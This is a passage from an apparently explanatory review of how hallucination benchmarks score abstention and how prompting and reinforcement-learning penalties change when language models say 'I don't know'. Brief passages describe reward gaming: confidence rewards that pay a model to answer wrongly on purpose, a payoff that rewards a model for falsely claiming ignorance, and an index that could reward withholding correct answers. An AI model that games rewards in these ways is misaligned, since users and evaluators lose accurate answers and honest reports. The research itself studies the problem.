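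A model that can answer few of the questions can still get a very low rate by declining to answer the rest. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the older version of the test in September 2026 was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Another small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%.

A model's rate also depends on its effort setting and the questions used. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. Argon's rate was 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the old questions, and 4% on the new ones a month later, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. Argon's rate may have dropped because faulty questions distort a cautious model's rate the most, since it makes so few genuine errors. Google may also have changed Argon, which it was still releasing to selected users at the time. Differences of ten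 points between models are therefore weak evidence about how they handle uncertainty, but these causes can't easily explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

The net score is less sensitive to which questions a model used to leave blank, but it can be nearly the same for models that guess at very different rates. On the old questions, Argon scored 42, with 50% accuracy and errors on about 8% of questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 43, with 63% accuracy and errors on about 19%.

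### What a 5% weight can do

Avoiding hallucinations counts for only 5% of the Intelligence Index, but the top models' scores are so close that it can decide first place. In October, Carbon scored 59 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. If the index simply adds up weighted percentages, the 39-point difference between their hallucination rates gave Carbon an advantage of about two points. Opus 5.5 would probably have led if it had matched Carbon's hallucination rate and kept its own accuracy.

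The way the index combines the two numbers has an odd side effect. On the same assumption, AA-Omniscience contributes 10A + 5(1 − H) points to the index. A model gains by answering one more question, instead of leaving it blank, if its chance of being right exceeds roughly

1 / (2(1 − A) + 1 − H)

This threshold is 50% for Argon, 58% for Carbon and 84% for Opus 5.5. For Fable 5.2 it is above 100%, so even an answer that is certain to be right lowers the total. With 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and nine blanks, the two parts add up to 10.04 points. If the model correctly answers one of the nine, accuracy adds 0.1 points, but the hallucination rate rises from 57% (12 out of 21) to 60% (12 out of 20), and the total falls to 10.00. A developer is unlikely to train a model to withhold correct answers for a few hundredths of a point. Using the net score would avoid the problem, since a correct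 answer always raises it.

### Calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

HLE reports calibration error alongside accuracy. This is the gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, and HLE suggests that a high value indicates hallucination. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%, and no reported accuracy had reached 30%.

Kalai and colleagues object that the number measures only how well a model judges an answer it has already given. Consider three models that each get 20 of 100 questions right:

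| Model | Replies to the other 80 questions | Stated confidence in its answers | Calibration error | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boaster | Wrong answers | 95% | 75 points | 80 |
| Realist | Wrong answers | 20% | 0 | 80 |
| Doubter | "I don't know" | 60% | 40 points | 0 |

The calibration error here covers only the questions each model answers. The realist scores best on it, despite giving as many false answers as the boaster, and the doubter scores poorly, despite giving no false answers. Kalai and colleagues mention a more extreme doubter, a model that is always right but states 0% confidence. That model never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error.

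Calibrated confidence is still useful. A user who reads the realist's "20%" can see that the answer needs checking, and a program could hide every answer below a chosen confidence level. Kalai and colleagues reply that some users ignore such warnings, so it may be better to withhold the answer. Whichever is better, HLE ranks all three models equally on accuracy.

### Why released models can't settle the causal question

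These results show that models with high accuracy can differ greatly in how often they abstain. They don't show that grading rules caused the difference, because released models also differ in size, training data, methods and how much they reason before answering. The scores also don't show what reward a developer used in training or how it chose which version to release.

Comparing successive models from one company removes only some of these differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the original test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. A new penalty for errors in training could explain this, but so could a better sense of which facts the model knows, or a larger and more capable model. Astra's price per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, was two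 and a half times Sol's.

At Google, the hallucination rate and accuracy both fell. Google released Argon even though it was five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier model. We can't tell how much of that drop came from Argon's caution, because accuracy combines knowledge with lucky guesses. Argon may know as much as the earlier model and guess less, or it may know less. Likewise, OpenAI's four-point gain could reflect a larger gain in knowledge, partly offset by fewer lucky guesses.

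AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect how well a model follows that instruction. A model with a low rate on the test could guess much more often in ordinary conversation, without that instruction.

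## Experiments that state the scoring rule in the prompt

Researchers can test how a model responds to a grading rule by stating the rule in the prompt, without retraining the model. A model that follows the rule should abstain when its confidence is below the threshold, and so abstain more often as the penalty for errors rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and in 2025 they left open whether existing models had it. In experiments, some models abstain much more when the prompt states the rule, while others answer almost everything even when an error loses 100 points.

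### How an open rubric changes the ranking

For their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They first used a closed rubric, a prompt containing only the question. They then added a statement of how much credit "I don't know" would earn, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9).

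For each condition, the table shows the model's points per 100 questions for its ordinary answers and for the consistency check, which abstains when two replies disagree.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
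| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The two closed-rubric columns show the same replies scored in two ways. The check lowers accuracy, but for Gemini 3 Pro it removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions, so it raises that model's score at any penalty above about 0.53. Under the open rubrics, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, so a developer who went by those scores would have a reason to adopt it.

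When the penalty is zero, abstaining can't raise the score, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two replies. The gains of one or two points at that penalty come from this choice, and a developer could use the same procedure with a closed rubric. The experiment shows which method scores higher, but not whether developers would act on the scores.

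At a penalty of 1, stating the rule without the check raised the four models' scores by 3 to 20 points. The check alone raised them by 7 to 23 points.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have beaten them. If Gemini 3 Pro's closed-rubric replies are rescored at a penalty of 3, they total about −13 points per 100 questions without the check and about +34 with it. Disagreement between two of the model's own attempts therefore reveals many errors that it still submitted when the prompt stated the penalty.

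Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions, once with a closed rubric and once with an instruction to give their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
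| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini on accuracy by 4.6 points but makes almost four times as many errors. (OpenAI's earlier test found higher accuracy for both models, also with o4-mini ahead.) When the prompt tells the models to guess, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points. Both comparisons use plain accuracy, so the change in prompt alone reversed the ranking.

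When asked to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 of those 62 right. Any penalty above roughly 0.1 points per wrong answer would make those guesses lower its score, so leaving most of those questions blank made sense when it wasn't asked to guess.

### Raising the stakes often changes little

One instruction was enough to switch GPT-5-mini from mostly abstaining to almost always answering. Getting models to abstain more has proved harder. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried prompting 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, before turning to training. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,273 questions in the style of medical licensing exams from MedQA, and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Every prompt allowed "I don't know". Four of the five versions also stated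 a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for wrong answers and told the model to maximize its expected reward.

On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 replies, and each model got between 6% and 36% of its answers wrong. A model with 6% wrong answers has a negative total score once the penalty per wrong answer exceeds about 16, so at penalties of 25 and 100, every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The models also almost never abstained on GSM8K.

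The results on GPQA were different. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and on 20.8% when an error lost 100 points. DeepSeek's V3 chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models were right to abstain more, but they still answered far too often. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, and accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74% across the 11 models.

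In some replies, a model raised the option of abstaining and then answered anyway. On a GSM8K question about two salaries, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, mentioned the five-point penalty and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then gave a wrong figure.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same in ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam and a harder selection of GPQA questions. How often the models abstained hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks.

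Models can respond to the offer of credit for abstaining but ignore how much credit is offered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The credit for "I don't know" varied, which changed the threshold. When credit is offered, the threshold is halfway between that credit and 1. Some versions of the prompt also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

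| Credit for "I don't know" | Threshold | GPT-5 mini's coverage | Coverage with the five principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | – |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Mentioning a credit of 0.2 cut coverage by 16 points. Raising the credit to 0.8 cut it by only 4 more points, and when the prompt included the principles, the same increase raised coverage slightly. Without the principles, GPT-4o mini's coverage changed even less, from 62.2% at the smallest credit to 61.2% at the largest.

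### Ignoring the rule or overrating the answer

A model that answers despite a penalty of 100 may be ignoring the penalty, or it may be more than 99% sure of its answer. These are hard to tell apart unless the payoffs give the model no reason to answer even when it is certain.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions with a "risk-informing prompt", which states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one version, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer and a refusal both earned nothing. A model therefore had nothing to gain by answering, and could expect to lose points unless it was completely certain. Yet the models refused only 6–42% of the GPQA questions.

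The same models refused 93–99% of the time when Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a pure gamble on four options and kept the payoffs. They could evidently identify a bad bet, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a science question.

Zong and colleagues tested a similar extreme, offering 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer. GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions for which it had the right answer, and 22% of the others. Saying "I don't know" would have scored more, but the prompt also told the model to say it if it "truly" didn't know. A model that knows the answer can get the 40 points only by falsely saying that it doesn't and reading that instruction loosely. Wu and colleagues' test avoids this problem because their models refused by giving the letter N, so they didn't have to claim not to know the answer.

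Overconfidence plays a part too. Wang and colleagues asked models for their confidence, then calculated how they would have scored if a program had applied the correct threshold to those numbers. Scores were on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, using the program raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

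Most of the loss therefore disappears when a program decides whether to answer. The rest comes from overstated confidence, since leaving every question blank would have scored zero. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 50 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever its decisions depend on, so the split between the two causes is approximate.

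Wu and colleagues found that models make better decisions when they handle one step at a time. In what they call prompt chaining, the model answers the question in one call, estimates its confidence in a second and decides whether to submit the answer in a third. The table shows the average points per question for the six models at a penalty of 8, which sets the threshold at 89%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

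| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Rule stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Rule stated, three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Rule stated, three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the rule barely helped, and neither did listing the three steps in a single prompt. Using separate prompts removed most of the loss, but the average model still scored no higher than if it had left every question blank. Reasoning models showed the same pattern. At the same penalty on GPQA, o3-mini scored −1.69 with no rule, −1.74 with the rule and −0.52 with separate prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68, −1.41 and −0.23 under the same three conditions.

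Separate prompts also made explicit calculations of expected value far more common. Without one, a model can also be too cautious. In one sampled reply, a model with 95% confidence declined to answer because of the possible 8-point loss, although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average. When the penalty was only a quarter of the reward, separate prompts lowered the average GPQA score from 0.35 to 0.30, because models declined questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

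### What I-CALM adds to "say if you don't know"

Zong and colleagues' full method, I-CALM, combines stated payoffs, a request for the model's confidence and the five principles. Its standard payoffs are 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right.

They compared it with a plain question and with a prompt that doesn't mention points but tells the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. The last column of the table applies the I-CALM payoffs to the published results for all three prompts.

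| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97.0% | 46.7% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 78.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 55.6% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70.4% | 67.5% | 0.36 |
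| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96.3% | 31.7% | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 0.21 |

I-CALM does much better than the plain question for all three models. But none reaches 70% selective accuracy with it, so under I-CALM's own payoffs each would have scored higher by always abstaining, which scores 0.40. The simpler prompt does better than I-CALM for two models and about as well for the third.

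Zong and colleagues instead judge the methods by how well abstention separates wrong answers from right ones. They can measure this because a model that abstains must also give its best guess. By this standard, the simpler prompt fails for Llama, which withheld nearly everything, right or wrong. With I-CALM, Llama withheld 69% of its wrong answers and only about 20% of its right ones. Which method is better depends on whether the payoffs match what a user wants. A user who valued "I don't know" at 0.4 would prefer Llama to withhold nearly everything, but few people would want a chatbot that rarely answers.

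Each part of the I-CALM prompt affects how often GPT-5 mini answers. The model answers 56% of questions with the full prompt, 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles, and 25% without the request for confidence. Varying the credit for "I don't know" from 0.2 to 0.8 has a much smaller effect.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that models respond to stakes when recalling facts but not when reasoning. They responded most clearly on SimpleQA and PopQA, which test recall, and most of the weakest responses were on mathematics and difficult exams. But the 11-model study doesn't fit this pattern. Its models never abstained on MedQA, which depends heavily on medical knowledge, and abstained most on GPQA, which often requires reasoning.

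Difficulty fits that study's results better, since the models got 85–96% of GSM8K right but far less of GPQA. A model that finds a question easy has little reason to abstain at a moderate penalty. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation either, because Wang and colleagues found almost no response to the scoring rule on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest test.

Newer models might be better at following a scoring rule. Wu and colleagues' main experiment used models from 2024, and the 11-model study used models from 2024 and 2025, whereas Kalai and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025. GPT-5-mini is the best check on this explanation because three of the studies tested it. It left 63% of SimpleQA blank without any mention of scoring, left 44% of PopQA blank with I-CALM, and hardly ever abstained on Humanity's Last Exam at any penalty. A difference between generations can't explain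 such different behaviour from one model.

That comparison has weaknesses. Zong and colleagues set GPT-5 mini to minimal reasoning effort, but their appendix lists the model identifier as GPT-5.5. With their plain prompt, the model answered every question in SimpleQA Verified, whereas Kalai and colleagues saw it abstain on most of the original SimpleQA. The effort setting, the prompt format or a mix-up over the model could each explain the difference. Model size may also matter, since Wang and colleagues tested none of the four large models in the *Nature* experiment.

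The evidence for wording is stronger, because researchers have changed the prompt while keeping the model and the questions the same. Llama's coverage of PopQA ranged from 0.2% to 96% depending on the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The version written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34% above that. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The main experiment used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate, so its results show what Gemma can do with a favourable prompt rather than a typical one.

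*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites other cases in which the way a prompt offers abstention mattered more than the stakes. In one, adding an "Unknown" option increased abstention on true-or-false questions. In another, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

Changing a prompt's wording can also give the model new information. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions from which the correct option is missing. A right answer would earn 4 points and a wrong one loses at most 2. If one option is assumed to be correct, answering therefore has a positive expected score whenever the model's confidence in its choice is above one third. A hint that all the options may be wrong gives the model a good reason to abstain without changing the payoffs.

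Prompts also differ in how much arithmetic they leave to the model. Kalai and colleagues' example of an open rubric states a penalty of 1 and adds that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Mohamadi and colleagues stated only the points and the goal of maximizing them. This difference may be one reason the *Nature* experiment found a clearer response, but neither team tried the other's prompt on the same models and questions.

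Abstention still barely changed when Wang and colleagues added a direct instruction to use the stated confidence to decide whether to answer. If a model responds this way, the developer may need a program to apply the confidence threshold, although too many wrong answers will still pass if the model is overconfident.

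## Experiments that train models with a penalty for errors

Researchers have also built penalties for errors into training, mostly with open models that have 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A penalty usually makes these models abstain more and err less. Training a single model to adjust its caution to a threshold stated in the prompt has proved much harder.

### Correctness-only training removes "I don't know"

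Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as ones with necessary information missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one collection before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models on all three collections, and 11 of the 12 final refusal rates were below 10%.

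In one of the altered problems, somebody erases one of the consecutive integers on a blackboard. The original says that the list begins with 1, but the altered version leaves this out. A model trained on correctness alone assumed, without basis, that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *AbstentionBench*, a wider test of 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with false premises and questions whose answers are out of date. Additional training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers. Reasoning models may differ from their predecessors in more than the reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding only correct answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain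 internal information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one. These models may therefore be able to recognize an unsolvable problem but lack the habit of abstaining.

Shi and colleagues restored most of the refusals without penalizing errors. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable problems instead of 8%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 contest problems, and changed less on three other tests.

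Under this reward, abstaining earns a higher expected score when the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. If the model is sure that a problem has a solution, even a wild guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". The method therefore teaches models to spot unanswerable questions, but not to admit that an answerable one is too hard for them. The model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable questions in the test were mathematical, so the model might have begun to decline answerable factual questions too.

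### The same model under two rewards

A cleaner test is to train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using GRPO and factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is binary grading on a different scale. The other gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error (L = 1). They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents.

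The table shows the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The abstentions are calculated from the other two.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
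| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

Correctness-only training raised accuracy in all four settings and almost eliminated abstention. Errors rose in three settings and fell in one, where Llama got much better at finding answers in the documents.

Terven and colleagues saw the same effect in an early phase of their work. They trained two versions of each of three models, one with binary grading and one with a penalty for errors that depended on a threshold t. They then scored both versions at thresholds of 60% and 80%, giving 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B scored about −13 points per 100 questions after binary training and +3 after training with the penalty. The penalty-trained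 version also scored higher for the other two models and on a second dataset.

These comparisons support Kalai and colleagues' argument as far as training rewards are concerned, but they don't test the influence of leaderboards.

### What a penalty of one point costs

With documents, the penalty-trained Llama gave 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the one trained on correctness alone, and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. It therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.27 points. In the other three settings, the break-even penalty is also below 0.3.

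How often the model abstained depended heavily on the kind of question. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the penalty-trained Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and gave a wrong answer the rest of the time, while the version trained on correctness alone was wrong nearly every time. On questions that ask for a comparison, such as which of two things is larger, the penalty-trained model's errors fell from 40% before training to 17%, mainly because it got more answers right, and abstentions rose by only four points.

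GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, which helps explain this selectivity. With a penalty of 1, "I don't know" scores above the group's average when there are more wrong answers than right ones, and below it when there are more right ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues found that abstention rose during training in groups with no right answer and fell in groups with at least one.

Still, the trained models did not abstain enough on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four tests, whose questions require several steps. Both models scored slightly below zero there, with and without documents, so they would have scored higher under the rule used in training if they had abstained every time.

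Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining when training Llama with documents. The selective accuracy in the table is calculated from their CRAG results.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Abstained | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 76% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best, but they judge all three models by a score that also gives zero for abstaining. If "I don't know" is worth half a point, the model trained with that reward scores highest, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user.

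R-Tuning, a supervised alternative, trains a model to abstain on a fixed list of questions. In the version that Wei, Yang and colleagues tested, the list contained the questions that the model failed in all 256 attempts before fine-tuning, which then taught it to reply "I don't know". After training on CRAG, this model declined 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model trained with the penalty declined 3% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Adding extra credit to the penalty reward for abstaining on the listed questions didn't improve it, possibly because a fixed list goes out of date as the model learns.

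### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues followed their prompting study with a training method they call Reinforced Hesitation. It uses the familiar scores of 1, 0 and −L and trains a separate copy of the model for each penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH (competition problems), and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA (medical exam questions). They also tested the medical models on MedQA, whose questions describe patients at much greater length. C stands for coverage and S for selective accuracy.

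| L | t | MATH: C | MATH: S | MedMCQA: C | MedMCQA: S | MedQA: C | MedQA: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | – | 0.5% | – |

On MATH, compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 removed 5.2 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 0.9 right ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed just 2.5 more wrong answers per 100 but 19 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 7.6 points. On the medical questions, coverage fell much faster, and the model abstained almost every time at a penalty of 10. The logic-puzzle model did the same at a penalty of 20.

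The medical models were probably worse at telling which of their answers were wrong. To measure this, Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions on which a penalized model usually abstained and checked how often the unpenalized model answered them correctly. At a penalty of 1, the unpenalized model got 34% of these questions right on MATH, compared with 88% of all MATH problems. The gap was smaller on MedMCQA, where it got 38% of these questions right, compared with 50% of all questions.

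High penalties also made the models withhold many correct answers. The unpenalized model was right 75% of the time on the MATH problems that the model trained with a penalty of 10 usually declined. Declining them all was still better than answering them all, because with a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. A model that could tell which of those problems were safe to answer would have kept many of the correct answers.

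The medical experiment also compares training with prompting. Before any training with a penalty, the model abstained on 6.6% of MedMCQA questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. After training with those penalties, it abstained on 46% and 93% of questions, respectively. The prompts alone had almost no effect, even though the model was capable of abstaining more often.

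Mohamadi and colleagues combined their models in a method they call cascading. A problem goes first to the model trained with the highest penalty, and each time a model abstains, the problem passes to one trained with a lower penalty. On MATH, the full chain from a penalty of 10 down to zero got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, using 1.6 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalized model got slightly more right, 91.1%, but used ten times as many attempts. When the chain stopped before the unpenalized model, it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. This was little better than using only the model with a penalty of 1, which got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong in a single attempt.

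### Attempts to train one model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each threshold is impractical if each user wants a different one. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to follow any threshold, using GRPO. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt along with the points, and applied the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors.

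On AIME 2024, a difficult American school contest, the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. Even at a threshold of zero, where abstaining can never score higher than answering, it abstained too much and often got fewer problems right than a model trained on correctness alone. Errors fell as training continued, so the model had become more cautious in general without learning to use the threshold.

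Wu, Liu and colleagues blamed the noise that comes from training on so many thresholds at once. They turned to training models to state their confidence, which lets a program apply the threshold afterwards. (Rewards for stated confidence can misfire too: Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that some of them pay a model to answer wrongly on purpose and report low confidence.)

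Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on MATH with a model whose prompts each stated a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. They point out that if a model ignores the stated penalty, its average score is the same as it would be under the average penalty. Training can therefore get stuck at one moderate level of caution.

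### How dividing by the standard deviation hides the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure in Wu, Liu and colleagues' experiments to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In most groups, this division cancels the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose that a group contains only two different scores, which differ by d, and that a share r of the replies has the higher one. The higher score is (1 − r)d above the group's average and the lower one is rd below it. The standard deviation is

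d × √(r(1 − r))

Dividing by it leaves

√((1 − r)/r) for the higher score and −√(r/(1 − r)) for the lower one

The difference d cancels out. If the group contains only errors and abstentions, d is the penalty itself, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. If it contains only right and wrong answers, d is 1 + L, and the size of the penalty again makes no difference. A group of only right answers and abstentions has no errors to penalize.

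The penalty can affect the result only in groups that contain all three outcomes. The table shows how far "I don't know" scores above or below the average in three groups of eight replies, before and after the division.

| Group of eight replies | Before, L = 1 | Before, L = 9 | After, L = 1 | After, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | +0.75 | +6.75 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 right, 6 abstaining | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
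| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | +0.25 | +4.25 | +0.30 | +0.89 |

After the division, the first group encourages abstention and the second discourages it, by the same amount whatever the threshold. Training mostly on such groups therefore does little to make a model abstain more at 90% than at 50%. He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. Groups with a single outcome, from which the model learns nothing, eventually dominated. When they repeated the method of Wu, Liu and colleagues, it failed again, both with eight replies per group and with 16.

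### RLEC's three changes

RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This restores the effect of the penalty but can make training unstable. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%, so a few groups with high thresholds can outweigh everything else in an update.

RLEC therefore also shrinks the scores at high thresholds. It multiplies all of them by (1 − t)^b, where b is between 0 and 1. This scaling leaves the threshold unchanged. With b = 0 the scores are the usual 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), and with b = 1 they are 1 − t, 0 and −t, as in Terven and colleagues.

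The remaining change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large penalties early on train the model to distinguish between thresholds, and the smaller ones later keep the updates stable.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions with supporting documents, after removing some of the documents. The prompt asked the model to answer only if its confidence met a stated target between 0 and 90%. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still nine points below the 90% target.

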